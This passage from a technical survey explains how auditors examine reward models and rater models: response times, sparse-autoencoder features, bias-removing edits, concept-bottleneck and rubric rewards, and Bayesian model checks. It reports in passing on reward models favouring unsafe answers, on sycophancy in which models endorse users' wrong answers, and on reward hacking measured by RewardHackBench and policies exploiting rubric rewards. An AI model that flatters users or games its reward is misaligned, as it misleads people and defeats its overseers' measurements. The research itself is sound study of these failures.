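The method gives an auditor a value of β for every judgment. The auditor can list the judgments the judge discounted, read them, and ask some of the raters to choose again with more time or information. If most of these raters stand by their choices, the judge was probably wrong to discount those judgments.

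### What response times reveal

Response times can show the strength of a preference without a judge. People tend to choose quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the options are about equally good. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until they have enough to decide.

The running total of evidence starts at zero. It drifts towards the better option at a speed v, the difference in reward, and random noise pushes it up and down along the way. If the total reaches +1/2, the person picks A, and if it reaches −1/2, they pick B. It follows that

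P(A preferred to B) = σ(v)

mean time = tanh(v/2) / (2v),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When v is 0, the mean time is 0.25. (The units of time are arbitrary.) The formula for choices is just the Bradley–Terry model, so the drift-diffusion model keeps the standard predictions about choices and adds predictions about time.

| Difference in reward, v | Better answer wins | Mean time | Number of untimed choices that one timed choice is worth |
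|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.19 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.12 | 7 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 0.07 | 78 |

A difference v of 4 is hard to tell from one of 7 by choices alone. A rater who makes 20 choices will pick the better answer every time with probability 70% when v is 4 and 98% when v is 7, so a perfect record is only weak evidence for the larger value. But the mean time per choice is about 40% shorter when v is 7, and 20 timed choices would usually be enough to detect that.

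The last column follows from error formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025). For a linear reward function, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but far more slowly when response times are included. Response times therefore help most when the rater has a strong preference and add almost nothing when the options are nearly tied.

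Response times can also help separate β from the size of the reward difference, which choices alone can't do. In the drift-diffusion model, β is the distance between the two boundaries, so raters with β = 0.5 stop when the evidence reaches ±1/4 and take a quarter as long as raters with β = 1 who make the same choices. Choices and times together can therefore distinguish a careful rater with a mild preference from a hasty rater with a strong one. This also assumes that the noise in the evidence is equally large for every rater, which the choices and times can't confirm.

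### Simulated and real response times

Sawarni and colleagues tested their method with neural networks on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. An existing image-scoring model supplied the true rewards, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the response times. Networks trained with the response times recovered the rewards more accurately than networks trained on choices alone. This shows that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but it provides no evidence that they do.

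In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) proved that with a linear reward function, their bound on the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of timed choices. They then analysed an experiment in which 100 people repeatedly chose between some money now and ten dollars later. For each person, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted about 40 others. The model got 6.3% of these wrong with response times and 7.5% without them, a small improvement of about half a choice per person.

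Including response times in the model also changed the inferred values, making almost 90% of the participants appear more patient. Echenique and colleagues trust these estimates more because they predict choices better, but good predictions don't guarantee that the inferred values are right.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of raters' response times, which avoids assuming an exact formula for them. It ranks times only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one rater. If a rater takes 1.2 seconds to choose between one pair of answers, 1.7 for a second pair and 2.3 for a third, the method trains the reward model to give the chosen answer the largest lead in the first pair and the smallest in the third. A comparison with nothing to rank it against contributes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix timed and untimed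 data.

In simulations, ResponseRank matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data. But real response times didn't help when Kaufmann and colleagues tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowdworkers' comparisons of chatbot answers. They suspect the recorded times were too long because raters also had to explain their choices and answer other questions. Reading time is probably a problem too, since two 500-word answers take about four minutes to read, which could easily hide a difference of a few seconds in deciding. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped comparisons by text length, but this wasn't enough.

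The same method worked much better with another measure of strength, the agreement among the four raters who had judged each pair. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points, and matched standard training with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement this way takes four judgments per pair. A developer could instead use those judgments on four different pairs, and the experiment doesn't show which would be better. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear improved accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

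### Raters who want different things

Response times could also help when raters disagree. In the earlier example, diagrams narrowly won because the choices didn't show how strongly the screen-reader users preferred plain text. According to the drift-diffusion model, these users would decide in 0.10 units of time on average and the others in 0.23, so response times would show that their preference was stronger.

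*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses response times to estimate the average preference. It gives each choice points based on how long the choice took. With boundaries at ±1/2, a choice made after 0.05 units of time counts for 8 points, and one made after 0.25 counts for 0.3. The points are positive for one answer and negative for the other, and with enough raters the average score approaches the true average preference. This works even if the raters are anonymous and each makes only one choice.

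The method did well on choices by 98 people between money now and money later. The researchers compared its estimated weights for money and delay with the average of separate fits for each person. The angle between the two was about 4 degrees, compared with 6 or 7 degrees when they used choices alone. Using choices alone was already close to the average, so this dataset didn't give the method much room to improve.

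The method can't distinguish a rater who clicks without reading from one with a very strong preference, because it assumes that all raters have the same boundary. Random clicks would mostly cancel out, but a crowdworker who always clicked immediately on the longer answer would have more influence than anyone who read both. The paper acknowledges that caution may vary between raters.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses response times to help predict the choices of new people. Its network takes a few of a person's past choices as input and predicts the next one. In simulations with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, adding response times raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for people similar to them. The network was also tested on 42 real people choosing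 between pairs of foods. Given 16 past choices by people from a group that wasn't in the training data, its accuracy was 70.5% with response times and 63.1% without.

Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unfamiliar people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, which seems too strong. Their proof concerns a simplified one-layer network, and under their own assumptions, an ordinary logistic regression could learn a new person's values from enough choices. Response times may still greatly reduce the number of choices needed.

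All of this requires developers to record usable response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* notes that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include them, and Sun and colleagues warn that they may be hard to collect reliably.

### What an auditor can do with one readable part

The drift-diffusion model makes predictions that an auditor can check. For example, when the same rater compares the same two answers many times, choosing the worse answer should take as long on average as choosing the better one. Psychologists often find instead that errors are faster when a task is difficult. An auditor could have a few raters repeat some comparisons, spaced out so that they don't remember their earlier choices, and check whether their errors are faster too. The Bradley–Terry model predicts nothing about time, so response times can't be used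 to test it.

Failing it wouldn't necessarily make the inferred preferences wrong. People can make fast errors if they start with a random leaning towards one answer. Echenique and colleagues proved that the ratio of the average choice to the average time still reveals the preference in that case, as long as the leanings average to zero.

However, response times don't solve the main problem in the coding example. The drift there is the confident answer's total lead, 2δ + w, so a rater who treats tone as a clue (δ) will decide just as quickly as one who enjoys it (w). Timing the choices makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate δ from w. Agreement between raters has the same limitation, because people who share a misconception will agree.

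An auditor also still can't read the reward itself. The auditor can see that a judgment had a β of 0.05 and therefore counted for little, but not what the network learned from the judgments that counted fully. To find out how a particular β affected the reward model, the auditor would have to change that β, retrain the model and compare the scores.

A named term for the suspected bias would be more useful here than a variable β. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* describes an earlier method, BARP, that gives each rater a separate bonus for items from a certain group and keeps it apart from the reward. In the coding example, the group would be confident answers. An auditor could then read each rater's bonus and remove it without changing the credit for correct code. But comparisons can show only how the bonuses differ between raters. If every rater gives a confident tone the same extra point,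 the model fits the data equally well whether it counts that point as bonus or reward.

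## What audits of learned reward models can find and fix

Most learned reward models have no named terms for an auditor to read. An auditor can still examine the feedback used to train the model or experiment on the trained network. Developers can also make audits easier by building the reward from parts that people can name.

### Describing the feedback

Preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of comparisons, too many for anyone to read closely. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, reduce a dataset to a short list of differences between answers and estimate how each difference affects raters' choices. Their method has three steps:

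1. A standard text network turns each answer into a list of numbers. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's captures how the two differ, but in a form nobody can read. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the result with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair.
2. GPT-5 looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what sets the answers apart, such as the use of emojis. A smaller model applies this description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the model's labels don't correlate with its activity.
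3. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The regression is essentially a Bradley–Terry model with named features in place of a network's unlabelled numbers. Here are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
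| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Sounding definite makes a response more likely to be preferred in the Reddit data but less likely in PRISM, whose annotators discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion. Developers often mix datasets like these, so they may be training a reward model on contradictory signals without knowing it.

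Movva and colleagues measured how much the list of features leaves out by comparing its AUC (area under the curve) with that of a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. Given one pair where the rater chose answer A and another where the rater chose answer B, AUC is the probability that a model rates A's chances higher in the first pair. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. On average, the named features scored 0.672 and the reward model scored 0.766, so the readable list captures about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

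Most of the shortfall comes from the text network in the first step. A regression on the network's raw numbers, which nobody can read, would score only about 0.70. Making the list readable therefore lowers the score only a little, but an auditor who relies on the list will miss about a third of what a reward model can learn from the data.

The method would also probably miss the effect of working code in the coding comparisons, though it might find the effect of tone. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, including coding questions, because the text network probably doesn't capture correctness.

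An auditor can run the first two steps before anyone rates the answers, to learn which differences a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair sound equally confident, even a large number of ratings won't show what raters think of confidence. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model instructed to express diverse values, and they differ more in content.

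### Relabelling what the raters chose

The strongest effect in LMArena was the penalty for refusals. In the pairs where this feature was most active, one answer typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly preferred the second. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 most extreme pairs and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no detectable loss on other questions.

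Guessing would score 25% on those safety questions, so the original model, which scored lower, had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The corrected model still gets more than half of them wrong, but that is a big improvement from changing 1,000 labels. The researchers could find which labels to change only because the feature had a name.

The features are correlational, and their names can mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability did very badly, probably because sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions, as the researchers found when they read the examples. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these comparisons could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, including in answers to people who ask about it.

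Describing the data also can't reveal preferences that the network acquired elsewhere, such as from its base model. Finding those requires testing the network itself.

### Removing a bias from the network

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias against hedging from their five reward models. They gave each network many answers in two versions, one direct and one that began with an admission of uncertainty, and recorded its internal numbers just before the final score. The average difference between the two versions is a direction in the space of those numbers, which we can call p and scale to length 1. They then removed this direction from every new answer:

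h′ = h − (p·h)p,

where h is the answer's list of internal numbers and p·h measures how far it extends along p. When the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, w·h, the edit gives

new score = old score − (p·h)(w·p).

The edit therefore removes whatever credit or penalty the network attached to that direction, without retraining. In the coding example, it could remove the point given for a confident tone. But if confident answers in the training data were also correct more often, the same direction might account for some of the credit given for correctness, and the edit would remove that too.

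Fein and colleagues looked for five biases and found that some were much easier to remove than others:

| Bias | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Against hedging | All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones | Smaller in all five |
| Length | An older model favoured long answers, and several newer ones penalised them | Smaller in both directions |
| Position in a list of options | Win rates varied by 2% to 28% between positions | Smaller in three models |
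| Agreement with the user | The models endorsed a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time | No reduction without side effects |
| Style of particular language models | Weak correlations with reward, about 0.1 on average | Probably too complex for this kind of edit |

The length result suggests that fixing a bias can create the opposite one. Developers curated the training data of the newer models to stop them from favouring long answers, and some of these models now prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

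The edits reduced accuracy only slightly. Together, the length, position and hedging edits lowered the average score on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, while the hedging edit alone left it at 70.1%. After the hedging edit, the models still preferred direct answers on questions they could answer correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong.

Removing credit for confidence can also destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers labeled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the models rewarded high confidence when they were right. For one model, the edit raised the correlation between rewarding confidence and being right from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because that model's reward for confidence already tracked its accuracy. A half-strength edit avoided the damage, but finding the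 right strength requires questions with known answers.

Agreement with the user was the hardest bias to fix. The researchers counted only questions a model had answered correctly before the user suggested anything, so endorsing a wrong suggestion was clearly a mistake. The edit couldn't reduce these mistakes without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The signal for agreement inside these networks seems to overlap with signals the models need.

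The same edit may also work on one reward model and have almost no effect on another. *reward-lens* (2026) extracted directions for six concepts, including confidence, agreement and hedging, and measured how closely each one aligned with the weights that produce the score, where 1 is a perfect match. The agreement direction reached 0.34 in a Skywork reward model, but no direction exceeded 0.08 in ArmoRM.

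### Finding features inside the reward model

Researchers have to choose a bias before they can build a direction for it. Sparse autoencoders allow a broader search because they produce thousands of features that researchers can sort afterwards. *SteerRM* (2026), for example, uses them to find features that respond to formatting, and suppresses those features while the reward model scores answers.

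Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, searched for features related to safety. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 comparisons from safety datasets and re-expressed the models' internal numbers as 16,384 features. They scored each feature by how much more active it was on chosen answers than on rejected ones:

score = (activity on chosen − activity on rejected) / (activity on both + C),

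where the constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and 32 of them received a 5. On a random sample of 500 features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave identical ratings more than 80% of the time.

A feature's description can be wrong even when agreement about its relevance is high. GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harm. But the feature's positive score means it was more active on the answers raters chose, which were mostly the safer ones. It may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals, and an auditor who penalised it because of its description could make the reward model less safe.

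Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to find comparisons that seemed to teach the model the wrong preference. Removing the worst 4% and retraining raised the larger model's safety score from 94.86 to 96.46, while removing a random 4% lowered it slightly. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because 4% was the best of five removal rates, but all five beat random removal. In another test, they corrupted a small share of the labels. Corrupting the comparisons that the features ranked highest reduced safety much more than corrupting random ones and left general chat scores largely unchanged. This is good evidence that the features identify data that affects safety, even if their descriptions are unreliable.

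### Testing whether an explanation is true

An auditor can test a suggested reason for a score by changing the answer and seeing whether the score changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with two language models. The first sees two answers and suggests reasons why the reward model scored one of them higher. The second rewrites both answers, adding the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one, while changing as little else as possible. A reason passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.

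He and colleagues used the results to train the explainer to prefer reasons that pass. For one reward model, GPT-4o's reasons passed in both directions 36% of the time, and the best trained explainer's reasons passed 48% of the time. For two other reward models, the best pass rates were 41% and 45%.

Even the best explanations passed the rewriting test only 48% of the time. Some failures may come from the rewriting itself, since it's hard to make a text less friendly without changing anything else. But the same explanations let a judge correctly predict, 92% of the time, which answer the reward model preferred. A reason can evidently predict a score without having caused it, so auditors shouldn't accept predictive accuracy as proof of an explanation.

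The researchers used 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B to identify six suspicious preferences: padding, polished language, repeating the user's context, covering more than the question asked, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. The changes can be as small as replacing "You can expect" with "You should expect", which is their example of assertive wording.

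They then added these behaviours to rejected answers and trained reward models to keep preferring the chosen ones. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives the scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks:

| Reward model | Original | With ordinary extra data | With data aimed at the biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
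| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

The targeted data worked best for all three models, but ordinary data produced at least 60% as much improvement. Without that comparison, a study would have attributed far too much of the improvement to the explanations.

### Building the reward from named parts

An auditor would have less to reconstruct if the reward consisted of named parts from the start. In a concept-bottleneck model, a network scores its input on concepts that people can name and makes its prediction from those scores alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, applied this to reward models, using ten concepts such as correctness, verbosity and safety:

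reward = Σ (weight of concept k for this question) × (answer's score on concept k).

The weights depend on the question, so correctness could count for more in a question about medicine than in a request for a poem. Someone has to label which answer is better on each concept, so the method collects the labels that should reduce the model's uncertainty the most. The model learned the concepts faster this way than with randomly chosen labels, and predicted preferences about as well.

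The experiment doesn't show that ten concepts are enough to describe what people want. The researchers calculated the overall preferences from GPT-4o's labels for those same ten concepts, so the concepts were bound to be enough. They also didn't compare the model with a black box or test what happens when someone edits a concept. Another problem is leakage, where a concept score carries information that its name doesn't suggest. For instance, a "correctness" score might also depend on tone if that helped to predict choices.

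Evidence from outside reward modelling suggests that whether edits help depends heavily on the quality of the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested concept-bottleneck models on a synthetic task about robots. With ideal concepts, correcting a standard model's mistaken concept values raised its accuracy by about 25 percentage points. When a language model wrote the concepts, such corrections lowered accuracy.

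*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SARM, a reward model whose concepts are not chosen by hand. SARM attaches a sparse autoencoder, already trained on ordinary text, to the first half of a Llama language model. The reward is a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features, with weights learned through standard Bradley–Terry training. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer.

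| Reward model | Billions of parameters | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, largest version | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| The same design with a random layer instead of the autoencoder | 4.3 | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, a black box | 7.5 | 71.8 |
| SARM, smaller versions | 2.0 and 2.7 | 62.5 and 64.2 |

The largest version shows that a reward made of sparse features can match a good black-box reward model. The smaller versions do much worse, but the comparison includes no black-box models of their size, so it's unclear whether the sparse features make them less accurate.

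Zhang and colleagues tested editing by changing the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety. Rewards for safe answers to risky questions rose, and other rewards hardly changed. They didn't train a policy on the edited reward, so the test shows only that the scores changed as intended.

SARM's labels need the same scrutiny as those in SAFER. GPT-4o described one feature with a positive weight as "ethical considerations", but one of the three published examples that activate it is a polite closing line inviting further questions. The reward model might partly be rewarding politeness.

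### Changing the reward and then the behaviour

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that editing a named part of a reward changes the model trained on it. The researchers used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, into 329 items that a grader can score separately, including overstating certainty and helping with harmful acts. The reward is a weighted sum of the 89 items that varied enough in the experiments or that the researchers wanted to change.

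The initial weights came from AI feedback. Each of three language models, with 12 to 20 billion parameters, ranked candidate answers based on the constitution, and the researchers fitted the weights to those rankings. They then changed selected weights, picked the candidate with the highest reward under the new weights for each prompt, and fine-tuned the language model on those answers.

Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones by the same amount moved all three models' answers to the right, even on political topics left out of training, but had little effect on how harmful the answers were. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful. The trade-off remained, but developers could choose a point along it.

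The researchers also found that their fitted reward encouraged sycophancy. They measured sycophancy by removing the user's opinion from the prompt, generating new answers and checking whether the substance changed. This test separates a model that agrees because the user is right from one that agrees with anything. The linear edit by Fein and colleagues couldn't make that distinction. Penalising sycophancy made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on new topics.

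Restricting the reward to named items can also block a bias that nobody has noticed. When preference labels contained a gender bias, black-box reward models largely reproduced it. The rubric passed on much less of it, presumably because none of its items rewards one gender over another. This restriction would give less protection in the coding example, since a bias towards confident answers could pass through the item on overstating certainty. But the bias would then show up as a positive weight on that item, where most people would expect a negative weight.

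Picking the best of several existing answers puts less optimization pressure on a reward than reinforcement learning does. Gaebler and colleagues note that policies can exploit rewards made from rubric items, and their experiments don't show how well this reward would resist exploitation under reinforcement learning.

### Measuring trade-offs with a model of politeness

Explicit human models can also help auditors measure what training has produced. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used one that psychologists had developed for polite speech. A speaker has tasted a friend's cake, privately gives it between one and five stars, and chooses one of eight descriptions, such as "not amazing". The value of each description is

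ω₁ × informativeness + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × self-presentation.

Informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the right number of stars. Kindness is the number of stars the listener expects after hearing the description. Self-presentation is how well the description conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The speaker chooses a description by the Boltzmann rule, with a consistency parameter α in place of β.

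Suppose a speaker is describing a one-star cake. A listener who hears "terrible" is 80% sure the cake got one star and expects 1.2 stars. A listener who hears "not amazing" is 30% sure of one star and expects 2.5. "Terrible" is then more informative by log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98, and "not amazing" is kinder by 1.3. Ignoring self-presentation, and with α = 5, a speaker who gives informativeness and kindness a weight of 0.5 each will choose "not amazing" over "terrible" 69% of the time. If the weights are 0.7 for informativeness and 0.3 for kindness, the figure falls to 19%. Murthy and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate the weights from language models' choices.

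*Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy and Qian, 2025) found that reasoning models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mostly gave more weight to being informative than to being kind. Instructions to prioritise one goal shifted these weights in the expected direction, but further than they shifted people's. Murthy and Qian had predicted that sycophancy would appear as a high weight on seeming kind and low weights on being informative and actually being kind. They found this pattern in all three companies' models when the prompt asked for an assistant that makes people feel good.

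The researchers also followed eight smaller training runs, which combined two base models, two feedback datasets and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of base model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method, which fits the evidence that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining.

These weights are easy to read, but there is only modest evidence that they describe the models well. The average squared error on held-out data was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. Random weights are easy to beat, so a comparison with a simpler model, such as one without self-presentation, would have been more informative. The test also covers only multiple-choice answers about things like cakes and poems, and it measures the trained language model rather than the reward used to train it.

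### When the audit is right and the rater was wrong

If all of these audits worked perfectly on the coding example, an auditor could find the one-point credit for tone, confirm it by rewriting answers, and remove it with a linear edit. But the results would be the same whether the raters enjoyed the tone or treated it as a clue.

Researchers therefore need other evidence to decide what counts as a bias. Fein and colleagues could treat the preference for direct wrong answers as a mistake because their questions had known answers, and they acknowledge that their study mostly covers such tasks. Movva and colleagues had to read the comparisons and look up the raters' politics to interpret the sustainability result.

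Many of the LMArena voters, by contrast, probably did want the answers they chose, so reversing their labels overruled a preference instead of correcting a mistake. The reversal was reasonable, given what the answers contained. But a developer could use the same procedure to overrule raters on any feature, and the regression would look the same whether the developer was protecting people or ignoring them.

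## Checking and correcting an explicit human model

To tell a rater's mistake from a preference, an auditor needs a situation where the two lead to different choices. An explicit human model makes such situations easier to find, because the auditor can change one named part and work out the new predictions. Most of the procedure for checking such a model comes from applied statistics. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) describes building, checking and comparing models as a tangled process in which people fit many models to one problem.

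### Listing the assumptions

In the coding example, the auditor wants to know what correct code and a confident tone are worth to raters. The inference depends on at least four assumptions:

- Raters follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.
- They read both answers and never click at random.
- They all have the same values and beliefs.
- A confident tone raises their belief that the code works by δ. The Bradley–Terry model sets δ to 0.

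The auditor can check the priors before looking at any data by simulating raters from them. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) calls this a prior predictive check. Suppose a researcher wants to assume little about the value of tone and gives it a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. About 65% of the simulated raters would then choose the same tone at least 99% of the time. Hardly anyone believes that about real raters, so the prior is too wide.

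### Comparing simulated raters with real ones

In a posterior predictive check, the auditor uses the fitted model to generate artificial datasets and compares them with the real one. The artificial data will match the overall 73% almost automatically, since the researcher fitted the model to that number. A useful check compares something else, such as the differences between raters.

Suppose 20 raters each compared 50 pairs that differed only in tone. The model predicts that each rater chose the confident answer about 37 times, with nearly all of them between 30 and 43. If ten raters chose it about 48 times and the other ten about 25 times, the overall share would still be 73%, but the assumption that all raters are alike would be wrong.

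A failed check may offer little guidance on how to build a better model, as *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) points out. A failure here could mean that the raters differ in how much they like a confident tone or in how much they trust it. Passing the check wouldn't settle the main question either, because both explanations of the 73% predict the same choices as long as the test results stay hidden.

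### Finding the assumption that matters

The auditor next changes one assumption at a time and checks which conclusions change. *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) describes this step, called sensitivity analysis, as an answer to the complaint that Bayesian methods are subjective, because everyone can see how the assumptions affect the conclusions. That is a little optimistic, since the analysis covers only the alternatives that somebody thought to try.

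The conclusion that matters most in the coding example is whether a wrong answer with three units of confidence outscores a plain correct one:

| Change to the model | Credit for correct code | Credit for a confident tone | Which answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 1, δ = 0) | 2 | 1 | The wrong one |
| β = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | The wrong one |
| 10% of choices are random clicks | 2.5 | 1.1 | The wrong one |
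| δ = 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | The correct one |
| δ = 0.5 | 2 | 0 | The correct one |

Of these changes, only the ones to δ reverse the ranking, so δ is the assumption worth paying to test.

### Showing raters the test results

The auditor takes pairs of answers that both pass their tests and differ only in tone, and shows raters the test results. Tone is then no longer evidence of whether the code works, so the confident answer's lead shrinks from 2δ + w to w, the value of the tone itself. Raters will still choose the confident answer 73% of the time if they enjoy the tone, but 50% of the time if they were using it as a clue to whether the code works.

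Each pair of opposite choices is (0.5 × 0.5)/(0.73 × 0.27), or about 1.27, times as likely if raters treated tone as a clue as it is if they enjoyed it. An even split therefore favours the clue explanation by only 3.3 to 1 over 10 comparisons, but by about 122 to 1 over 40. If raters instead chose the confident answer 29 times out of 40, the evidence would favour enjoyment by about 66 to 1.

These odds compare only the two extremes. A rater who partly enjoys the tone and partly relies on it (δ = 0.25, w = 0.5) would choose the confident answer 62% of the time, and an even split over 40 comparisons is evidence against this possibility by only 3.5 to 1. Estimating w directly is more useful. After an even split, 40 comparisons put w within about 0.6 of zero, and 400 put it within 0.2.

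The difference matters for safety. The policy in the earlier example starts with a 10% share of wrong, very confident answers and trains with λ = 0.5. The upper limit on the share of wrong answers after training is about 8% with 40 comparisons and 0.7% with 400.

This experiment can mislead. Raters may suspect that the tests missed something and still treat a confident tone as a weak clue. If δ only fell to 0.1, they would choose the confident answer 55% of the time even if they didn't enjoy its tone at all. The auditor should therefore ask them afterwards how likely each answer is to work. An even split could also come from two sets of raters with opposite tastes, which the auditor can detect by having raters repeat some comparisons. The auditor should also choose at random which raters see the test results, so that nothing else differs systematically between the groups.

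### Changing δ and rerunning the inference

If the split is even, the auditor sets δ to 0.5 and reruns the inference. The value of tone becomes 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and the credit for correct code stays at 2. The corrected model predicts 73% when the results are hidden and 50% when raters can see them. The auditor can check both predictions on new pairs.

A standard reward model would learn very little from the same test. Suppose its training data contains 10,000 comparisons of tone with hidden results, and the developer adds the 400 new ones. The network has no input that records what raters could see, so it fits the overall share, which drops from 73.1% to 72.2%, and the credit for tone falls from 1 to 0.96. In the explicit model, the 400 comparisons determine δ, which changes how the model interprets the other 10,000.

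A developer with a black-box reward model could still use the result, for example by removing the reward for tone with a linear edit. Or they could show every rater the test results from the start. *RLHS* takes a similar approach to advice. An evaluator judges a chatbot's recommendation only after seeing a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the product the user bought had the features they needed. The judgments are less reliable if the simulation is inaccurate.

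One round of checking may not be enough. *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis* (2024) notes that new data, more time or new ideas can be reasons to rebuild a model.

### A robot that asks what it missed

Robotics researchers have done something close to this audit. Suppose a person guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop, and the distance to the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature of the task its own β. Distance to the laptop then affects the demonstrations only through the product of its β and how much the person cares about it, so an inattentive person and an indifferent one look the same.

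The program first simulates people who attend to a feature and people who ignore it, to learn how much the feature varies in each case. If the feature's variation in the real demonstrations suggests that people ignored it, the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. The program then gives that feature a low β in the old demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and reruns the inference.

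Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Some requests for demonstrations named the neglected feature, some came after the robot had shown its current behaviour, and some came with no guidance. The table shows how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores:

| Request | β changed for the named feature | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Names the feature | Yes | +0.021 |
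| Names the feature | No | −0.017 |
| Shows the robot's behaviour | No | −0.016 |
| No guidance | No | −0.018 |

Naming the feature helped only when the researchers also changed β. When they applied the same change to all three kinds of request, the differences between the requests were no longer significant. So most of the gain came from correcting the human model. The explanation still mattered, because without it the researchers would have had no reason to assume that people had attended to that feature.

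The gains were small, and the study skipped the hardest part of the audit. Participants knew beforehand that all four features mattered, so nobody was really indifferent to any of them, and the robot always named the right feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask people whether a feature matters to them.

### Letting people reject an explanation

People can also check the inferred reward directly. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that learned from drivers who stop for people walking dogs. The data contains no dogs on their own. One reward function that fits the data makes the car stop for people with dogs, and another makes it stop for people or dogs.

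The program shows a tester how much each feature contributed to the reward in a familiar scene. If the explanation gives dogs almost no weight, the tester can reject it, because the car might not stop for a stray. The program then presents an explanation from another reward function that fits the data, and the tester picks the better of the two. Bayesian inference rules out reward functions that conflict with the tester's answers.

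Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five simple simulated tasks. More driving data of the same kind eventually stopped helping, while feedback on explanations kept improving the reward. In new levels of a coin-collecting game, a standard method earned nothing, but with 256 pairs of ranked explanations the average score was 29.1 out of a possible 29.3.

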